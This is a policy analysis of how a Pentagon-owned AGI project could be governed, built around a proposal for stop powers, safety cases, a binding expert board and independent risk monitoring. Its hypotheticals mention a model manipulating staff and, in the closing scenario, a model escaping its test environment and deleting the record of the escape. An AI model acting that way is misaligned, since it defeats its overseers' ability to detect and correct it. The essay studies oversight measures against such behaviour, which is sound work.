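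Tabletop exercises can show how officials might argue in a crisis, but they cannot provide probabilities. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game at RAND. In the game, players advised the president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. A leading US company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

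Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China. Both groups needed to know whether the technical claims were true. A government in that position might start a program within weeks, relying on the claims of a company that wanted government funding.

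Players in another RAND game also favored escalation despite poor information, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* in the newsletter Faster, Please. In the scenario, evidence suggested but did not prove that China was using a powerful AI system for cyberattacks. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access to Chinese networks before they lost it. They had no prepared plans and did not know how far comparable US models had progressed.

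An exercise in Europe is more relevant to government ownership. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, criminals exploited a fictional AI model from a developer that the state had publicly backed and funded. Players found that acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance. If the Pentagon owned an AGI, it would have even more reason to play down a fault, since it would have no separate company to blame.

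RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) is an interview with Jim Mitre, who helped set up the Pentagon's AI office. He said a Manhattan Project-style effort "makes perfect sense" for someone concerned only with keeping the US lead, but it might provoke China to race. He said a moratorium would reduce the risk of losing control of AI but might let another country get ahead. He wanted a strategy that did not pursue one goal at the expense of all the others.

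### Safety features for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to make seven recommendations for a project under direct government control. It does not argue for or against such a project, or report how many people were interviewed or where they disagreed. It is therefore better evidence of what a careful design might include than of how many experts support each part.

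Her central advice is to keep the option of abandoning the race if alignment proves too hard. RAND later made a similar recommendation in its strategy for superintelligence, which was to keep options open and prepare emergency plans, according to Clark. The first four features would determine whether a Pentagon program could abandon the race.

#### Getting warnings to the top

Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability from a list of dangerous abilities. The threshold for a report should be well below the threshold for a pause, so that leaders have time to think.

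For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, has long run the system. The department could probably build a similar channel without a new law, but it would have to let contractors write the messages, because a company's engineers would often be the first to notice a danger.

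Staff also need a way to challenge a decision. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee who disagrees on a technical matter can take the case to a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, and can appeal the panel's decision. An employee who wants to stay anonymous can have a colleague present the case. The Pentagon's inspector general accepts complaints from whistleblowers, but misconduct investigations are poorly suited to settling technical disagreements before a deadline.

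A panel like this conflicts only mildly with the chain of command if it gives advice, but much more if it can reverse a commander's decision. Legal protection for people who use it is also uncertain. Federal law protects contractor employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," a standard that is hard to meet when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests covering anyone who reasonably believes a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, a change Congress would have to make.

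#### Stopping a run

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by calling a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the stop might have an hour to justify it to the project's auditors and risk analysts. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision.

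Pentagon organizations already allow some stops of this kind. Sailors can halt flight operations on a carrier, and range safety officers can destroy a missile in flight. Commanders accept these powers because the stops are usually brief and the danger is visible, but a training run might stay paused for months because of a test result that the program's leaders do not believe.

The defense secretary could give staff this power by memo, but only a statute would make it permanent. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone might abuse the power to sabotage the project. A weaker version would let staff request a pause and require the auditors to answer quickly. That would reduce the risk of sabotage but be slower in a real emergency.

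She also wants developers to be required to present a safety case at fixed checkpoints: before training, after its main stage, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gains access to new systems or data. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

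She concedes that it may become possible to train a very advanced model before anyone can make a convincing safety case for it. Applying her checkpoints strictly would then stop the project, perhaps for years. A government that had founded the project to beat China would find that hard to accept, which is the most serious practical objection to her plan.

#### A board that can refuse

A civilian-led board of technical experts would decide whether the project could train a model with much more computing power than before, and whether staff could use a new model for research. Routine decisions would need a simple majority. Dangerous and possibly irreversible ones, such as resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority.

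The Pentagon has nothing like this. The Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee consists mostly of senior officials with other jobs, and the operational test office can report a bad result but cannot forbid deployment. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, has the right kind of members. The president nominates up to five experts for the Senate to confirm, and no more than three may belong to one party. But the energy secretary must respond to the board's recommendations and can reject them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions are binding, is a closer model for such a board's powers.

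A binding board would conflict with the chain of command, because title 10 gives the defense secretary authority over the whole department. Only Congress could let a board refuse the secretary. Even then, a president might argue that no board can limit the commander in chief, or might replace the board's members. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended.

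Finding people with the right expertise is another difficulty. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom did not know some basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She would recruit from independent safety groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from people who have tested defense technology. Critics could reasonably object that safety groups attract people who are already worried. A board with a mix of views would be easier to defend but might reach fewer decisions.

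Another way to limit one government's control is to share it among several. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project among allied countries in which the leaders of every founding member could shut down the data centers. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions, including those about deployment, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This arrangement would restrain a president better than a domestic board could, but it would be almost impossible to combine with Pentagon ownership, because the department would have to give foreign leaders the power to shut down a military system.

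#### Audit and risk monitoring

Hastings-Woodhouse separates internal audit from risk monitoring. The audit team would check that staff follow the safety rules and look for weaknesses in the rules. The risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no say in whether the project continues, so that people who want the project to deliver could not adjust the estimate to suit their plans.

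The Pentagon has more capacity for auditing than for analyzing AI risk. Its inspector general can demand records and must report to Congress, and GAO can examine its programs, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has enough technical knowledge of AI. The AI office once had a chief of AI assurance, Jane Pinelis, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon announces new leadership for chief digital, AI office*. Most posts in the office's responsible AI division are now empty.

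The secretary could set up both teams right away. Making them independent would take longer, because officials inside the program would still control the teams' pay and promotions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general like the one Congress created for reconstruction in Afghanistan. Congress would also have to decide how much such an inspector could see, since the law lets the defense secretary block the ordinary inspector general's work on some sensitive matters.

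#### The other three features

A geopolitics division would track foreign AI programs and plan for crises such as the theft of the model's weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the Pentagon house the division but would keep it separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. People on the Manhattan Project mistakenly feared a German bomb, which supports keeping the two groups separate.

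A verification project would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI, possibly through controls in the chips. She would put it in an Energy Department laboratory, even if the AGI project were elsewhere. The work would need less secrecy, and other countries could join it. It would also make a pause easier to defend, because US officials could check whether China had paused too.

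The last feature is a plan for using AI to do AI research, with a hard limit on how much it may speed up the work. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend 30 times as many hours a week reviewing it. By the same reasoning, if AI made research 10 times faster (AIR-10), a project with 20 full-time reviewers would need 200 to examine its work as closely as before. AI could do some of the reviewing, but the project would then have to trust the systems it was trying to check.

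### A dangerous capability a week before delivery

Suppose a program has promised a model to Indo-Pacific Command, and the model's final training run is due to end just before delivery. A week before the delivery date, evaluators find that the model can break out of its test environment and delete the record of its escape. They want to stop the run while they investigate.

| Owner | Who could stop the run without the board | What the board would change |
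|---|---|---|
| DARPA | The company doing the training; DARPA too, if its agreement includes that power | The board could stop the run if the agreement or a statute bound the company |
| The AI office | The office's chief, unless a superior overruled him | No Pentagon official could restart the run without a vote |
| A new entity | Its director, unless the secretary overruled the director | The director and the secretary would both need the board's approval to restart |

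The president could order a halt in any of these cases. The table assumes that the AI office or the new entity controls the computers. If a company ran them, the agency would need the same contractual power as DARPA.

Under an ordinary DARPA agreement, the evaluators would first have to persuade their own company. If its executives refused, the evaluators could call the DARPA program manager, who might agree with them but have no right to halt the run. The manager could threaten to withhold the next payment, which would have little effect on a company that expected to sell the model elsewhere. But DARPA could more easily accept a late delivery, because it normally hands over research rather than filling a commander's order.

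At the AI office, the warning would go to Cameron Stanley, who reports on deployment speed every month. He could stop the run, but his superior, Emil Michael, could order him to continue. Michael also receives the monthly progress reports on the department's main AI projects, so he would be hearing an appeal about a deadline for which he is partly responsible. He is also a member of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, ExecutiveGov reported, so taking the matter there would not bypass him entirely.

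In a new entity, the answer would depend on the founding documents. A director appointed by memo would be in much the same position as Stanley. A director with a fixed term and a second superior outside the Pentagon, as at Naval Reactors, could refuse the commander without risking the job. But that independence would not help if the director wanted to keep a promise to deliver. The evaluators would then face a leader whom almost nobody else could overrule.

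Under Hastings-Woodhouse's system, the evaluators could stop the run by calling the designated colleague, without first having to persuade any of these people. The auditors and risk analysts would get a written justification within about an hour, and the board would hear of a credible threat within several more hours. The developers would then have to make a safety case before training could resume.

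She does not define a supermajority. If it meant two-thirds, a full board of five would need four votes to resume training, so any two members could keep the run stopped. Since no party could hold more than three seats, at least one of the four votes would have to come from outside the largest party. If the president filled the seats, this rule would strongly protect against a secretary in a hurry. It would also let two overcautious members delay a safe model that commanders were waiting for.

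Even if the training run were stopped, an impatient official could send Indo-Pacific Command last week's copy of the model, because developers save copies throughout training. Hastings-Woodhouse would give the board power over training and the use of models for research, but leave decisions about military strategy to others. One of her checkpoints covers giving a model access to new systems. It might apply to a commander's network, but officials could argue that it doesn't. Congress could settle the matter in advance by requiring the board's approval before anyone outside the program receives any version of the model.
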